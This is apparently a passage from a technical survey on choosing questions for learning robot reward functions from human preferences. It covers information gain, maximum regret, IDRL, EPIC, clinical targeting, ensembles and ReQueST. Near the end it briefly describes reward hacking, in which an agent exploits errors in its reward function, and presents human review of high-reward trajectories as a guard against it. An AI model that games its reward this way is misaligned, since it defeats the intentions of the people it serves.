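### What the 2019 experiments found

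Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 people with random weights in each of four tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing objects into baskets, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. To avoid a search for every question, they generated 500,000 random pairs of trajectories in advance and picked the best pair each time. Information gain learned faster than volume removal in all four tasks, with or without the "about equal" option. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes when answering questions chosen by information gain, especially early questions.

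The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for tests with a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart. At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants preferred the behaviour the robot learned through information gain (p < 0.05).

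The comparison is limited because participants began by ranking the features, described in plain language, so that they would answer consistently. People who haven't first thought about what they want may find the same questions harder.

### Starting from flawed demonstrations

One comparison can provide at most 1 bit of information, so a robot that starts with none needs many comparisons. A demonstration provides much more. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) therefore had the person demonstrate the task before answering questions. They proved that this order gives the most information, since the robot can then ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear.

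This works less well if the demonstrations leave the robot confident and wrong, so Merker and colleagues correct the robot's belief before the first question. Their program sorts the features into three groups. It uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to find the features the teacher neglected, and it asks a language model ten times whether each feature matters to the task. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the belief and adjusts it for each group. It flattens the distribution for neglected features and holds the weight of each irrelevant feature near zero, more tightly the more often the language model called that feature irrelevant. The researchers call the result an *informed prior*, a prior being the belief before the questions begin.

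Merker and colleagues tested it with a simulated arm that carried a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, such as a banana. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the relevant features, which made 20 cases. They then used each learned reward function to pick 20 trajectories and scored those trajectories with the true reward function.

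On average, the informed prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The biggest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The bell-shaped approximation alone did worse than the standard method, so the improvement came from the editing. But if the program mistakenly sorts a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information and needs several answers to recover it.

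The researchers also tested the method on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, with a box standing in for a cat on the counter. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the robot carried the knife noticeably closer to it after ten standard questions than it did with the informed prior. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, all the methods, including random questions, did about equally well. The stored trajectories pointed the knife in so many directions that almost any pair was informative about blade direction, but few trajectories kept clear of both the cat and the stove.

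### Telling the person what to look at

The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about. In Merker and colleagues' study, it told participants, for example, that it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asked them to focus on this when comparing the trajectories. To account for this, the response model gives each feature its own β and sets β to zero for every feature the person is supposed to ignore.

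Twelve people answered ten questions about each of two tasks under all four combinations of prior (standard or informed) and explanation (with or without). The informed prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). Each helped about equally on its own, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate gains.

| What the robot used | Workload (0 to 100) | Average rank (1 = most preferred) |
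|---|---|---|
| Standard prior, no explanation | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior, no explanation | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard prior, explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed prior, explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Explanations reduced the workload and made the questions easier to understand and answer. The difference in ranks could be due to chance (p = 0.23). Participants disagreed about being told where to look. One found it easier to teach the robot after learning what the robot was uncertain about, while another "liked balancing" the features without such guidance.

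Merker and colleagues tested the questions under favourable conditions. They told participants the four goals, so nobody had to work out their own preferences, and they gave the robot the correct list of neglected features instead of having it diagnose them. All the questions used simulated video because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm is unsafe. A safety filter would have removed the bad trajectories, but a reward function learned only from acceptable behaviour tends to overrate behaviour that people reject.

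An earlier group of 12 people had corrected the same kind of mistake by moving the robot's arm. They reported far more physical effort, 31.7 on the same scale compared with 3.8 for answering questions. The difference in overall workload was smaller and not statistically significant.

Explanations can do harm if they continue too long. If the owner attends only to the laptop, the robot learns from each answer whether more distance from the laptop is better, but not how much closer to a person the cup may come in exchange. The robot becomes more certain that the laptop matters and raises the weight it gives to the laptop. Because the weights must stay inside a ball of radius 1, the others shrink, and the robot loses the balance it had learned from the demonstrations.

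In simulation, this happened when the teacher had neglected a single feature. The robot's performance peaked after a few questions and then fell. When the teacher had neglected two features, the explained questions did about as well as the ordinary ones. With the standard prior, performance leveled off lower with explanations than without them in every setting, because explanations also kept the answers from correcting false beliefs about irrelevant features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when or how fast to do so.

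Explanations looked better in the human study than in the simulations, probably because the simulated people could weigh eight features at once without effort. Real people can't, so they have more to gain from narrowing their attention.

### When the response model is wrong

Information gain depends on the response model twice, once to choose the question and again to interpret the answer. The rationality parameter β shows how much can go wrong. Suppose an owner who doesn't mind the rug picks the detour by mistake, which happens 27% of the time if the true β is 1. The robot's belief that the owner *does* mind then depends on the β it assumes:

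| Assumed β | Belief before the answer | Belief after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

In this case, assuming too low a β wastes questions, while assuming too high a β makes the robot confident in the wrong reward function. Too high a β also removes the protection against hard questions. With a reward gap of 0.1, the information gain is 0.002 bits at β = 1 but 0.94 bits at β = 50. A robot that overestimates how reliably people choose would therefore ask them to compare 24.9 and 25.1 mph.

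β has no natural value because it always multiplies the reward, so its value depends on how the designers scale their features. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) study a robot that asks about its next action when the value of information is high enough. They set β by hand to suit the size of the rewards and how accurate they thought people were.

The robot could learn β along with the weights. Bıyık and colleagues derive two ways to do this. One counts only information about the weights but needs a separate sample of weights for every possible β. The other treats β as one more unknown, which takes far less computation but uses some of the questions to learn β. They tried the second method on the "about equal" parameter δ. The robot learned more slowly than when it knew δ, but still faster than without the "about equal" option.

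No single value of β helps if people err in a consistent direction, so Horter and colleagues lower it for answers that look biased. They judge the chosen answer as well as the question, because someone with statistical training may answer correctly where most people go wrong, and that answer deserves more weight. In their main tests, three out of four training labels favoured the biased option, and language models trained with the adjusted β chose biased options less often. But the researchers constructed those labels from problems with a known best answer. It would be much harder to recognise a biased answer about how someone likes to be driven.

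A different error arises when the machine pools answers from several people. *Learning Objectives and Preferences* describes a car turning left across the path of another. A timid driver stops and an aggressive one turns quickly, and both avoid a collision. A car that learns a single reward function from both drivers hits the other vehicle. Pairwise choices can't in general separate the different people's reward functions, however many the machine collects, but rankings of several trajectories can.

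### What people judge when they compare trajectories

All these methods also assume that people choose between two clips by comparing the total reward earned within each. Suppose the coffee robot shows two clips of three moves from the door. In one it starts along the detour, and in the other it wanders off and ends up no nearer the sofa. Neither touches the rug, so both earn −1.5 and the model predicts that the owner is equally likely to choose either. Nearly any owner would choose the clip that makes progress. The robot then has to attribute the choice to some feature that happens to differ between the clips, such as the distance to the window.

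Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compare this assumption with one in which people judge a clip by its regret, or how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that regret fits people's choices better and leads to more accurate reward functions. Regret is harder to use because the machine has to work out the best behaviour for each candidate reward function before it can predict an answer.

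Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the model rather than improve the model. When they displayed the total reward or the regret of each clip, participants followed the corresponding model closely. This is only a proof of concept, since it requires already knowing the reward function. Training people to judge clips in one of these ways worked about as well, but when participants had to apply the training to a new task, they no longer conformed to one of the models, perhaps because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question takes no extra effort and also had significant effects, but only for some models in some settings.

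## Questions that count only differences in behaviour

Suppose a robot has four policies to choose from and four equally likely candidates for its owner's reward function. The owner never makes mistakes but will answer only one question.

| True reward function | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Candidate 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
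| Candidate 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Candidate 4 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 7.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Candidates 1 and 2 are different reward functions, but they disagree only about states that none of the four policies visits.

"C or D?" splits the candidates two and two, so the answer provides 1 bit of information about the reward function. "A or B?" separates candidate 4 from the other three, so its answer provides only 0.81 bits. A robot that maximises information gain therefore asks "C or D?"

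Yet neither C nor D is the best policy under any candidate. If the owner says "C", the robot follows A and earns 10. If the owner says "D", candidates 3 and 4 remain, and the robot's best choice is B, which is worth either 0 or 20. Its expected reward is 10 in both cases, compared with 7.5 for following A without asking. The answer to "A or B?" identifies the optimal policy, so the robot earns 10 three times out of four and 20 otherwise, or 12.5 on average. "A or B?" therefore has a value of information of 5, compared with 2.5 for "C or D?", even though it is less informative.

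The ranking reverses if the robot learns in this building but will work in another, where only C and D are possible. There, "C or D?" is worth 0.5 and "A or B?" is worth 0.25. If the owner were willing to answer both questions, the order of asking wouldn't matter, because the robot would end up with the same belief either way.

Ranking questions by their value of information would give the right answer in both buildings, but it takes a lot of replanning. Several researchers have looked for scores that take less computation and still ignore differences that don't affect behaviour.

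### Paths with high mutual regret

One remedy is to show the person only behaviour that might be optimal. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) did this in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*. Their program takes two candidates, *w* and *w′*, plans the best path for each, and scores the pair by

$$P(w)\,P(w')\,\big[R(w, w') + R(w', w)\big].$$

Here *R*(*w*, *w′*) is the regret of following the best path for *w* when *w′* is true. The person sees the two paths with the highest score. Unlike minimax regret, the score depends on how probable the candidates are.

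In the four-policy example, C and D can't appear in a question because neither is optimal for any candidate. Candidates 1, 2 and 3 share an optimal policy, so any two of them score zero, however different their formulas are. Candidates 1 and 4 score 30, because following B loses 10 points if candidate 1 is true and following A loses 20 if candidate 4 is true. No pair scores higher, so the robot asks "A or B?"

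The method is useful if many different weights lead to only a few kinds of behaviour. Wilde and colleagues found this when they drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a driving task. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few narrow groups.

Finding the best pair exactly is hard, so for the driving tasks the program draws 200 weight vectors, plans a path for each in advance, and compares all 40,000 pairs. The planner sometimes returns a poor path, which the program replaces with a better stored path if it has one.

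Wilde and colleagues compared the maximum-regret method with Bıyık and colleagues' information gain, using simulated people who answered ten questions. In a driving task with four features, information gain learned the weights more accurately, but the two methods produced equally good driving. In a harder version with more features, information gain still had a median path error of about 5% after ten questions, while three-quarters of the maximum-regret runs were almost exactly right after eight.

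The third task involved a mobile robot and 18 areas that a user wanted it to use or avoid. After five questions, maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run, even though it estimated the weights as poorly as information gain did.

| Task | Correct answers, information gain | Correct answers, maximum regret | Correlation of weight error with path error in new scenes | Correlation of path error with path error in new scenes |
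|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 84% | 94% | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Driving, more features | 92% | 96% | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Mobile robot | 99% | 99% | None | None |

Questions chosen by maximum regret were at least as easy to answer as those chosen by information gain, even though maximum regret doesn't measure how hard a question is. Two paths tend to be easy to tell apart when each would be a serious mistake under the other's candidate reward function.

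One objection to judging a reward function by the behaviour it produces is that the behaviour might be good in only one scene. The last two columns address this. For the driving task, Wilde and colleagues made 200 estimates of the weights for each of 40 simulated users. They compared the errors in the original scene with the errors in five scenes where the other car started somewhere else. Path error in the original scene predicted the errors in the new scenes much better than weight error did, unless the weights were almost perfect.

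These new scenes were close variants of the old one. In the mobile-robot task, where new scenes had different start and goal positions, neither error predicted anything. Each feature described one area of the floor, so learning about one route revealed little about areas on another. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) later reviewed the measures used to evaluate reward learning for robots. Most of these measures fall into two classes, and the review showed that both classes can fail to indicate how good the learned behaviour is.

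### Information about a difference in value

The maximum-regret method can only ask people to compare whole paths. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) separates what the robot needs to know from what it asks. In the paper's example, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. It has time for four moves, and only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn, so the robot needs ratings for only those two foods. A method that tried to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four.

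The robot could ask whichever question reveals most about which policy is optimal. Lindner and colleagues rejected this target because keeping a probability for every possible policy is impractical. It would also lead the robot to spend questions on policies that are almost equally good. Their method, IDRL, works in two steps. It first picks the two plausibly optimal policies whose difference in value is most uncertain:

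$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'}\; H\big(G(\pi) - G(\pi')\big).$$

The value *G*(π) of a policy π is uncertain because the rewards are uncertain. The robot then asks the question whose answer provides the most information about the difference in value between two policies, *G*(π₁) − *G*(π₂). The question can be of any type, such as a request to rate one state or compare two short clips.

If the belief about the rewards is Gaussian, so that a mean and a table of covariances Σ describe it completely, both steps only require calculating a variance:

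$$\text{Var}\big[G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)\big] = (f_1 - f_2)^\top\, \Sigma\, (f_1 - f_2).$$

The vectors *f*₁ and *f*₂ hold the policies' visitation frequencies. Both routes visit the cherry equally often, so its entry in *f*₁ − *f*₂ is zero and its reward does not affect the difference in reward between the routes. Suppose the rewards of the apple and the corn are independent and each has a variance of 1. The difference in reward between the routes then has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces this variance to 1, while an exact rating of the cherry leaves it at 2.

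In the four-policy example, A and B are the only plausibly optimal policies. "A or B?" provides 0.81 bits about the difference between the values of A and B, and "C or D?" provides 0.31, so the ranking of the two questions by information gain reverses.

The robot finds plausibly optimal policies by drawing reward functions from its belief and solving for the best policy under each. Lindner and colleagues usually used five policies and replaced them after every answer. This takes most of the computing time, as their tests with two simulated robots show. Each robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and it could ask for 20 ratings of short clips:

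| How the robot chose questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 | 2–3 hours |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 | 2–3 hours |
| IDRL, policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 | About 40 hours |
| IDRL, policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 | About 20 and 10 hours |

Ordinary information gain did no better than random questions here. It spread its questions along the whole corridor, while IDRL began with clips near the starting position and moved on as the robot learned to go further.

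In smaller environments, IDRL also found better policies with fewer questions, although its reward estimates were usually less accurate overall. One of these environments was a chain of 20 states. In the first ten, both actions move the robot to the right, so the rewards there can't affect its decisions.

IDRL's advantage over information gain was small in a driving task like the one Wilde and colleagues used. A version of IDRL for neural networks learned faster on average across eight simulated movement tasks, but in a few of them it did worse than random questions. It took about 80 hours to run, compared with 20 for the alternatives.

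Lindner and colleagues also tested maximum regret in the driving task, where it did worse than its inventors, Wilde and colleagues, had reported. Lindner's team couldn't find out why, because the original code wasn't public and the two studies differed in several ways, including the formula for regret. The original formula used a ratio of two values, which makes little sense when rewards can be negative, so Lindner's team used the difference instead, as Wilde's team had suggested. Maximum regret may therefore depend heavily on details of its implementation. Both studies used only simulated answers in their tests.

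### Letting the designer define similarity

Both methods need a planner that can find good behaviour for any candidate. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. The designer supplies a function *f*(*w*, *w′*) that measures how alike two reward functions are in whatever way matters for the task. The robot then looks for the question that should bring its learned reward function closest to the true one by that measure.

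Since the robot doesn't know the true reward function, a second random draw from its belief stands in for it. The score of a question is the expected similarity of two draws after the answer:

$$\sum_q P(q)\; \mathbb{E}_{w,w' \mid q}\big[f(w, w')\big].$$

As it stands, this formula requires a new sample of candidates for each possible answer to every question. Bayes' rule avoids that. After answer *q*, the probability of *w* is *P*(*w*) *P*(*q* | *w*) / *P*(*q*), and the same goes for *w′*. Substituting both puts *P*(*q*) in the denominator twice, and one of these cancels the *P*(*q*) at the front:

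$$\sum_q \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q \mid w)\,P(q \mid w')\,f(w, w')\big]}{P(q)}.$$

The average now runs over the current belief, so one sample of candidates is enough to score every question. The similarities don't depend on the question either, so the robot can calculate them once per round and reuse them.

For the four-policy example, let *f* be 1 if two candidates have the same optimal policy and 0 otherwise. The score is then the chance that two drawn candidates have the same optimal policy. If the robot will work in the building where only C and D are available, *f* can instead be 1 when the candidates rank those two policies the same way.

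| Similarity measure | Before asking | After "C or D?" | After "A or B?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same optimal policy among all four | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Same choice between C and D | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |

Changing *f* tells the robot which building matters, and each measure picks the question that is worth more there.

Information gain is a special case. If *f* is the logarithm of the probability that the updated belief gives to *w*, its average is minus the remaining entropy, so maximising the score means maximising information gain. This choice of *f* ignores *w′*, so the robot gets no extra credit when the remaining candidates behave alike.

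Ellis and colleagues tried three more useful measures. The first checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. The second turns each reward function into Boltzmann probabilities over a set of trajectories and measures how far apart the probabilities are. For both, the designer supplies comparisons or trajectories from the place where the robot will work, but nobody has to find the best behaviour there.

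### EPIC distance

The third measure is EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. This is the distance with which Gleave and colleagues compare reward functions without training any policies. It first removes potential-based shaping by replacing each reward with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where *S*, *A* and *S′* are a random state, action and next state. Shaping adds γΦ(*s′*) to the first term, but it also takes γΦ(*s′*) away from the second, so the two cancel. The third term cancels −Φ(*s*) in the same way, and the last removes any constant added to all the rewards.

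The method then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

$$\sqrt{(1 - \rho)/2},$$

which is 0 if one reward function is a positive multiple of the other plus shaping, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues get a guaranteed upper limit on regret by multiplying this distance by 16*K*/(1 − γ) and by the overall size of the rewards. *K* is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the chosen set. With γ = 0.95, the factor 16/(1 − γ) alone is 320, so the guarantee is strong only when the distance is tiny.

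EPIC compares reward functions differently from IDRL or maximum regret. Its set of transitions can include ones that are impossible in the training environment, since these may become possible later. EPIC treats candidates 1 and 2 as different if the set covers the states where they disagree, even though they agree about all four policies. It ignores only differences that could not matter in any environment with the same states and actions.

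A learned reward function may give meaningless values to transitions unlike any in its training data. To avoid this problem, Wulfe et al. (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, compare reward functions only on transitions close to the training data, and use an approximate model of the environment to remove shaping. In simulated physical tasks, their measure of distance between reward functions predicted the performance of the resulting policies significantly better than earlier measures did.

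### Learning in one place for use in another

Ellis and colleagues tested their method on problems where the robot asks questions in one setting and uses the answers in another. In the first problem, each trajectory was a list of 15 random features, ten of which had a different distribution in the second setting. The measures based on predicted answers and on Boltzmann probabilities both beat information gain, and each did best when the researchers scored the results by that same measure.

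The second test simulated a robot arm feeding a patient. The robot had to learn where to hold the spoon. It learned from comparisons of movements by one make of arm, and what it learned was for use with another make. This was the only test with the detailed transitions that EPIC requires. All three measures beat information gain, whichever of the three the researchers used to score the results.

In the third test, Reddit comments took the place of the robot's trajectories. The program asked about comments from a veterinary forum and then had to judge writing in a philosophy forum. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as sentiment and reading difficulty. Both measures again did better than information gain. But after many questions, the measure based on Boltzmann probabilities did worse than the other one, even when the results were scored with the Boltzmann measure itself. Ellis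 and colleagues suggest that choosing questions one at a time may be the cause.

Every test, including the Reddit one, used simulated answers and randomly chosen true reward functions. Ellis and colleagues scored the learned reward functions by their similarity to the true ones and didn't train policies on them. The results therefore show that a robot can choose questions to improve similarity by a given measure, but not how much better the robot would then behave.

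The score rewards agreement among the remaining candidates, which is useful only if they are close to the truth. Choosing one question at a time has a general guarantee when the measure has a form of diminishing returns, but Ellis and colleagues didn't show that any of their three measures has this property.

### When the two aims diverge

Information about the reward is often also information about behaviour. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) compared the two as goals for choosing questions in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their robot picks a state and asks an expert to show what they would do from there. One version picks the state where the answer should reveal most about the reward function, and another picks the state where it should reveal most about the robot's own mistakes.

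A mistake is defined by the *immediate regret* of the robot's policy in a state, which is the reward lost by taking the policy's action there once and acting optimally afterwards. The robot compares its action with each alternative and classifies the result as no loss, a loss below a small threshold, or a larger loss. A question's score is the information gain about these classes. Once the robot is sure that one action beats another, it has no reason to ask how much better.

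The aim is a policy that is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that its regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Bajgar and colleagues proved that, until the robot has such a policy, some state always offers at least a minimum amount of information. Dividing the initial uncertainty by this minimum gives an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations.

The limit is far too high to use for planning. With 64 states, four actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ equal to 0.1, the formula gives more than two trillion demonstrations. The limit is still useful because it shows that learning can't stall, as it can with some earlier rules. One of those rules selects the states where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In a test environment with a "jail", where every action has the same result, it kept selecting the jail forever.

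The experiments used two kinds of grid in which every square had a random reward. On a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting squares, the best method was a version of the behaviour-based score that multiplies the immediate regret in each state by how often the robot's policy visits that state. It reached zero regret by about the 50th question, well ahead of the method that sought information about the reward. Without this weighting, the behaviour-based score did no better than the reward-based one, so the method had to account for which states the robot would visit as well as which decisions were in doubt.

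On an 8-by-8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, the two scores did about equally well, both at learning the reward function and at reducing regret. Nearly every square mattered for some starting position, so there was little to gain by ignoring any of them.

### Choosing a treatment

The same distinction arises in medicine. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice between two standard drugs for Parkinson's disease. One drug may improve a patient's tremor but worsen their thinking, and there is no standard scale for weighing these effects. The paper's program shows a clinician two sets of outcomes, each covering 13 symptoms and complications, and asks which is better for a patient of a given age, sex and length of illness.

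The questions are meant to help decide which drug to give. Giordani and colleagues define the treatment effect as the probability that a patient's outcome with one drug would be preferable to a similar patient's outcome with the other, so a value above one-half favours the first drug. They score each question by its information gain about the treatment effect, averaged over the patients who need a decision. A question with a very uncertain answer can still score zero, because the trade-off it concerns may not affect the choice of drug for any of those patients.

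They built a cohort of 2,000 patients from real records, with simulated outcomes under both drugs, and compared four ways of choosing questions. The table shows the average squared error in the estimated treatment effect after 80 answers, multiplied by 1,000:

| Difference between the drugs | Random questions | Information about the preferences | Information about answers for target patients | Information about the treatment effect |
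|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Mild | 10.6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Strong | 24.3 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

The method in the third column also takes into account which patients matter, but it is designed to predict each comparison between outcomes. The method in the last column estimates only the average of those comparisons, which determines the treatment. When the drugs' outcomes differed mildly, the last column's method had about a third of the third column's regret after 80 answers. By 150 answers, the two methods had nearly the same error. When the outcomes were almost identical, the three information-based methods tied.

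A formula stood in for the clinician in these tests, so the results have no clinical meaning yet. Real clinicians would disagree with one another and might struggle to compare 13 outcomes at once. Giordani and colleagues also warn that concentrating on the target patients may make the learned preferences less accurate for groups that are rare among those patients.

### The case for plain information gain

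Ordinary information gain doesn't require planning for each candidate. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses both information gain and maximum regret to choose questions, which people answer by moving a slider to show how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another. The information-gain formula hardly changes, because it sums over slider positions instead of two answers. Maximum regret still requires a planner that can find the best path for any set of weights. If planning takes hours or often fails, information gain may be the better choice, even if the robot asks a few unnecessary questions.

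Sometimes researchers want to learn the reward function itself. Bajgar and colleagues mention those who want to understand what motivates mice in a maze or what drivers care about. For them, it may be worth asking a question to learn the exact penalty for a state that everyone avoids.

The other main argument against a behaviour-based score is that it leaves gaps in the learned reward, which may matter if the reward is reused in a new environment. A robot that asks "A or B?" and hears "A" knows what to do in its own building, but it would still choose wrongly between C and D a third of the time. Lindner and colleagues accept that IDRL may not be the best method for learning a reward function that generalises. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines the information gain of any feedback relative to the application that the learned reward will be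 used for.

But plain information gain isn't reliably efficient at learning the whole reward function. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), predicting a person's preferences with an error of 10% took 958 random questions, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a rule that includes information gain as one part of its score. As the number of outcome dimensions grew, information gain eventually needed more questions than random selection. A designer who knows which features matter can help by building that knowledge into the prior instead of changing the score, as Merker and colleagues do.

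Uncertainty about the future environment isn't always a reason to prefer information gain either. Lindner and colleagues suggest looking for a reward function that leads to good policies across a range of possible environments. Suppose the robot in the four-policy example doesn't know which of the two buildings it will work in. "A or B?" is still the better question unless the robot has more than a 91% chance of working in the building with only C and D, because a mistake there loses one point, while a mistake in the other building loses 10 or 20.

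## Questions for neural-network reward models

Most of the methods so far describe a trajectory by a short list of features and learn a weight for each. A robot that sees only camera images has no such list. The usual solution is a neural network that takes a state or an image as input and outputs a reward. Each setting of the network's weights is then a candidate reward function, and even a small network has thousands of weights.

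A machine can't list the candidate reward functions that a neural network can represent, and sampling them takes a lot of computation. Even if the belief about 5,000 weights were Gaussian, its covariance matrix would have 25 million entries. Calculating information gain requires sampled candidates, so researchers who wanted to use neural networks first had to find a substitute for the belief.

### Networks that disagree

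One substitute is an *ensemble*, a few networks trained separately on the person's answers. Where the answers don't determine the reward, the networks tend to make different predictions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained three reward networks, each on a different random resample of the answers. Their program drew ten times as many pairs of video clips as it needed and kept the pairs where the networks' predictions varied most.

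The clips lasted one or two seconds and showed the agent's behaviour while it trained on the current reward estimate. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

In some tasks, agents did better when Christiano and colleagues picked pairs at random rather than by disagreement. They called their disagreement rule "a crude approximation" and would have preferred to use the expected value of information. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes expected information gain as the ideal.

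Disagreement can mislead because it ignores how sure each network is. Suppose one network slightly favours clip A and another slightly favours clip B. If the program looks only at which clip each network favours, they disagree as much as two networks can. But both expect the person to choose almost at random, so the answer would provide hardly any information. Comparing the predicted probabilities helps, though it can still rank questions wrongly:

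| Pair of clips | Chance of "A", first network | Chance of "A", second network | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| Second pair | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.08 |

The first pair has slightly higher variance, but the second pair is nearly three times as informative. If the person answers "B" to the second pair, the second network is almost certainly wrong, since it gave that answer a probability of only 0.01.

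However, information gain can't fix a bad ensemble. Three networks are a tiny sample, and if they all make the same mistake, both scores are zero.

The questions were also limited to things the agent had already done. In one test, when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. The early clips didn't cover the situations the agent reached later, so new questions were needed as its behaviour changed. To provide clips for those questions, a robot in the real world would have to act on a half-learned reward function.

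### Constructing behaviour that never happened

Reddy and colleagues designed their method of labelling imagined trajectories to avoid this. They call it ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization") and illustrate its purpose with the trolley problem. A train is heading along one track, and the conductor can divert it to another. One moral rule is to harm as few people as possible. Another is never to divert the train towards anyone.

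| People on the current track | People on the other track | Harm as few as possible | Never divert towards anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Stay | Stay |
| 1 | 3 | Stay | Stay |
| 3 | 0 | Divert | Divert |
| 5 | 1 | Divert | Stay |

If only the first three situations are common in training, no amount of ordinary data can show which rule the person holds. The machine needs to construct the last situation and ask the person about it.

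Ideally, the machine would choose the trajectory with the highest value of information. To calculate this exactly, for every set of labels the person might give, it would have to retrain the reward networks, find the best policy for the new reward, and average the true reward over everything that policy might do. With three possible labels per step, a 50-step trajectory has about 7 × 10²³ such sets. The machine would also need to know the deployment environment, and Reddy and colleagues assume it doesn't.

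ReQueST therefore uses four simpler scores and constructs one trajectory for each in every round. In a car-racing game, they led to these questions:

| What the score looks for | Why it may help | What the imagined car did |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement between networks | The labels are likely to change the reward model | Drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
| Highest predicted reward | The model may be wrong about what is good | Drove down the road and made a turn |
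| Lowest predicted reward | Unsafe states are rare in ordinary data | Left the road as quickly as possible |
| Greatest difference from labelled trajectories | Early estimates of uncertainty are unreliable | Stayed still |

Asking a person about the trajectories with the highest predicted reward helps guard against *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits an error in its reward function. The person can correct the error before any agent acts on it.

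The disagreement score uses four networks, each of which gives probabilities that a step is good, neutral or unsafe. For a single step, the score is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p) \;=\; H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} H(p_i).$$

On the left, the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* measures how far each network's probabilities *p*ᵢ are from the average, *p̄*. The right side is the information gain of the step's label, with the four networks as the sample of candidates. So this version of disagreement does account for each network's confidence. But ReQueST averages the score over the steps of a trajectory, and neighbouring steps often look alike, so it can overvalue a trajectory whose labels would all provide the same information.

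An optimiser searches for the trajectory. A frame of the racing game contains more than 12,000 numbers, so an encoder network first compresses it to 32, and a decoder can turn these back into an image. The optimiser then makes small changes to the imagined trajectory τ that raise

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where *J* is one of the four scores and *p* is the trajectory's probability under the learned model of the environment. The constant λ sets the penalty for unrealistic behaviour. The person labels every step, the networks retrain on all the labels, and the next round begins. The person can stop once the behaviour with the highest and lowest predicted reward looks right and the uncertain cases are hard for a human to judge too.

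### What ReQueST learned

Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated people. In a navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. The agent started near the goal during training and near the trap in the test.

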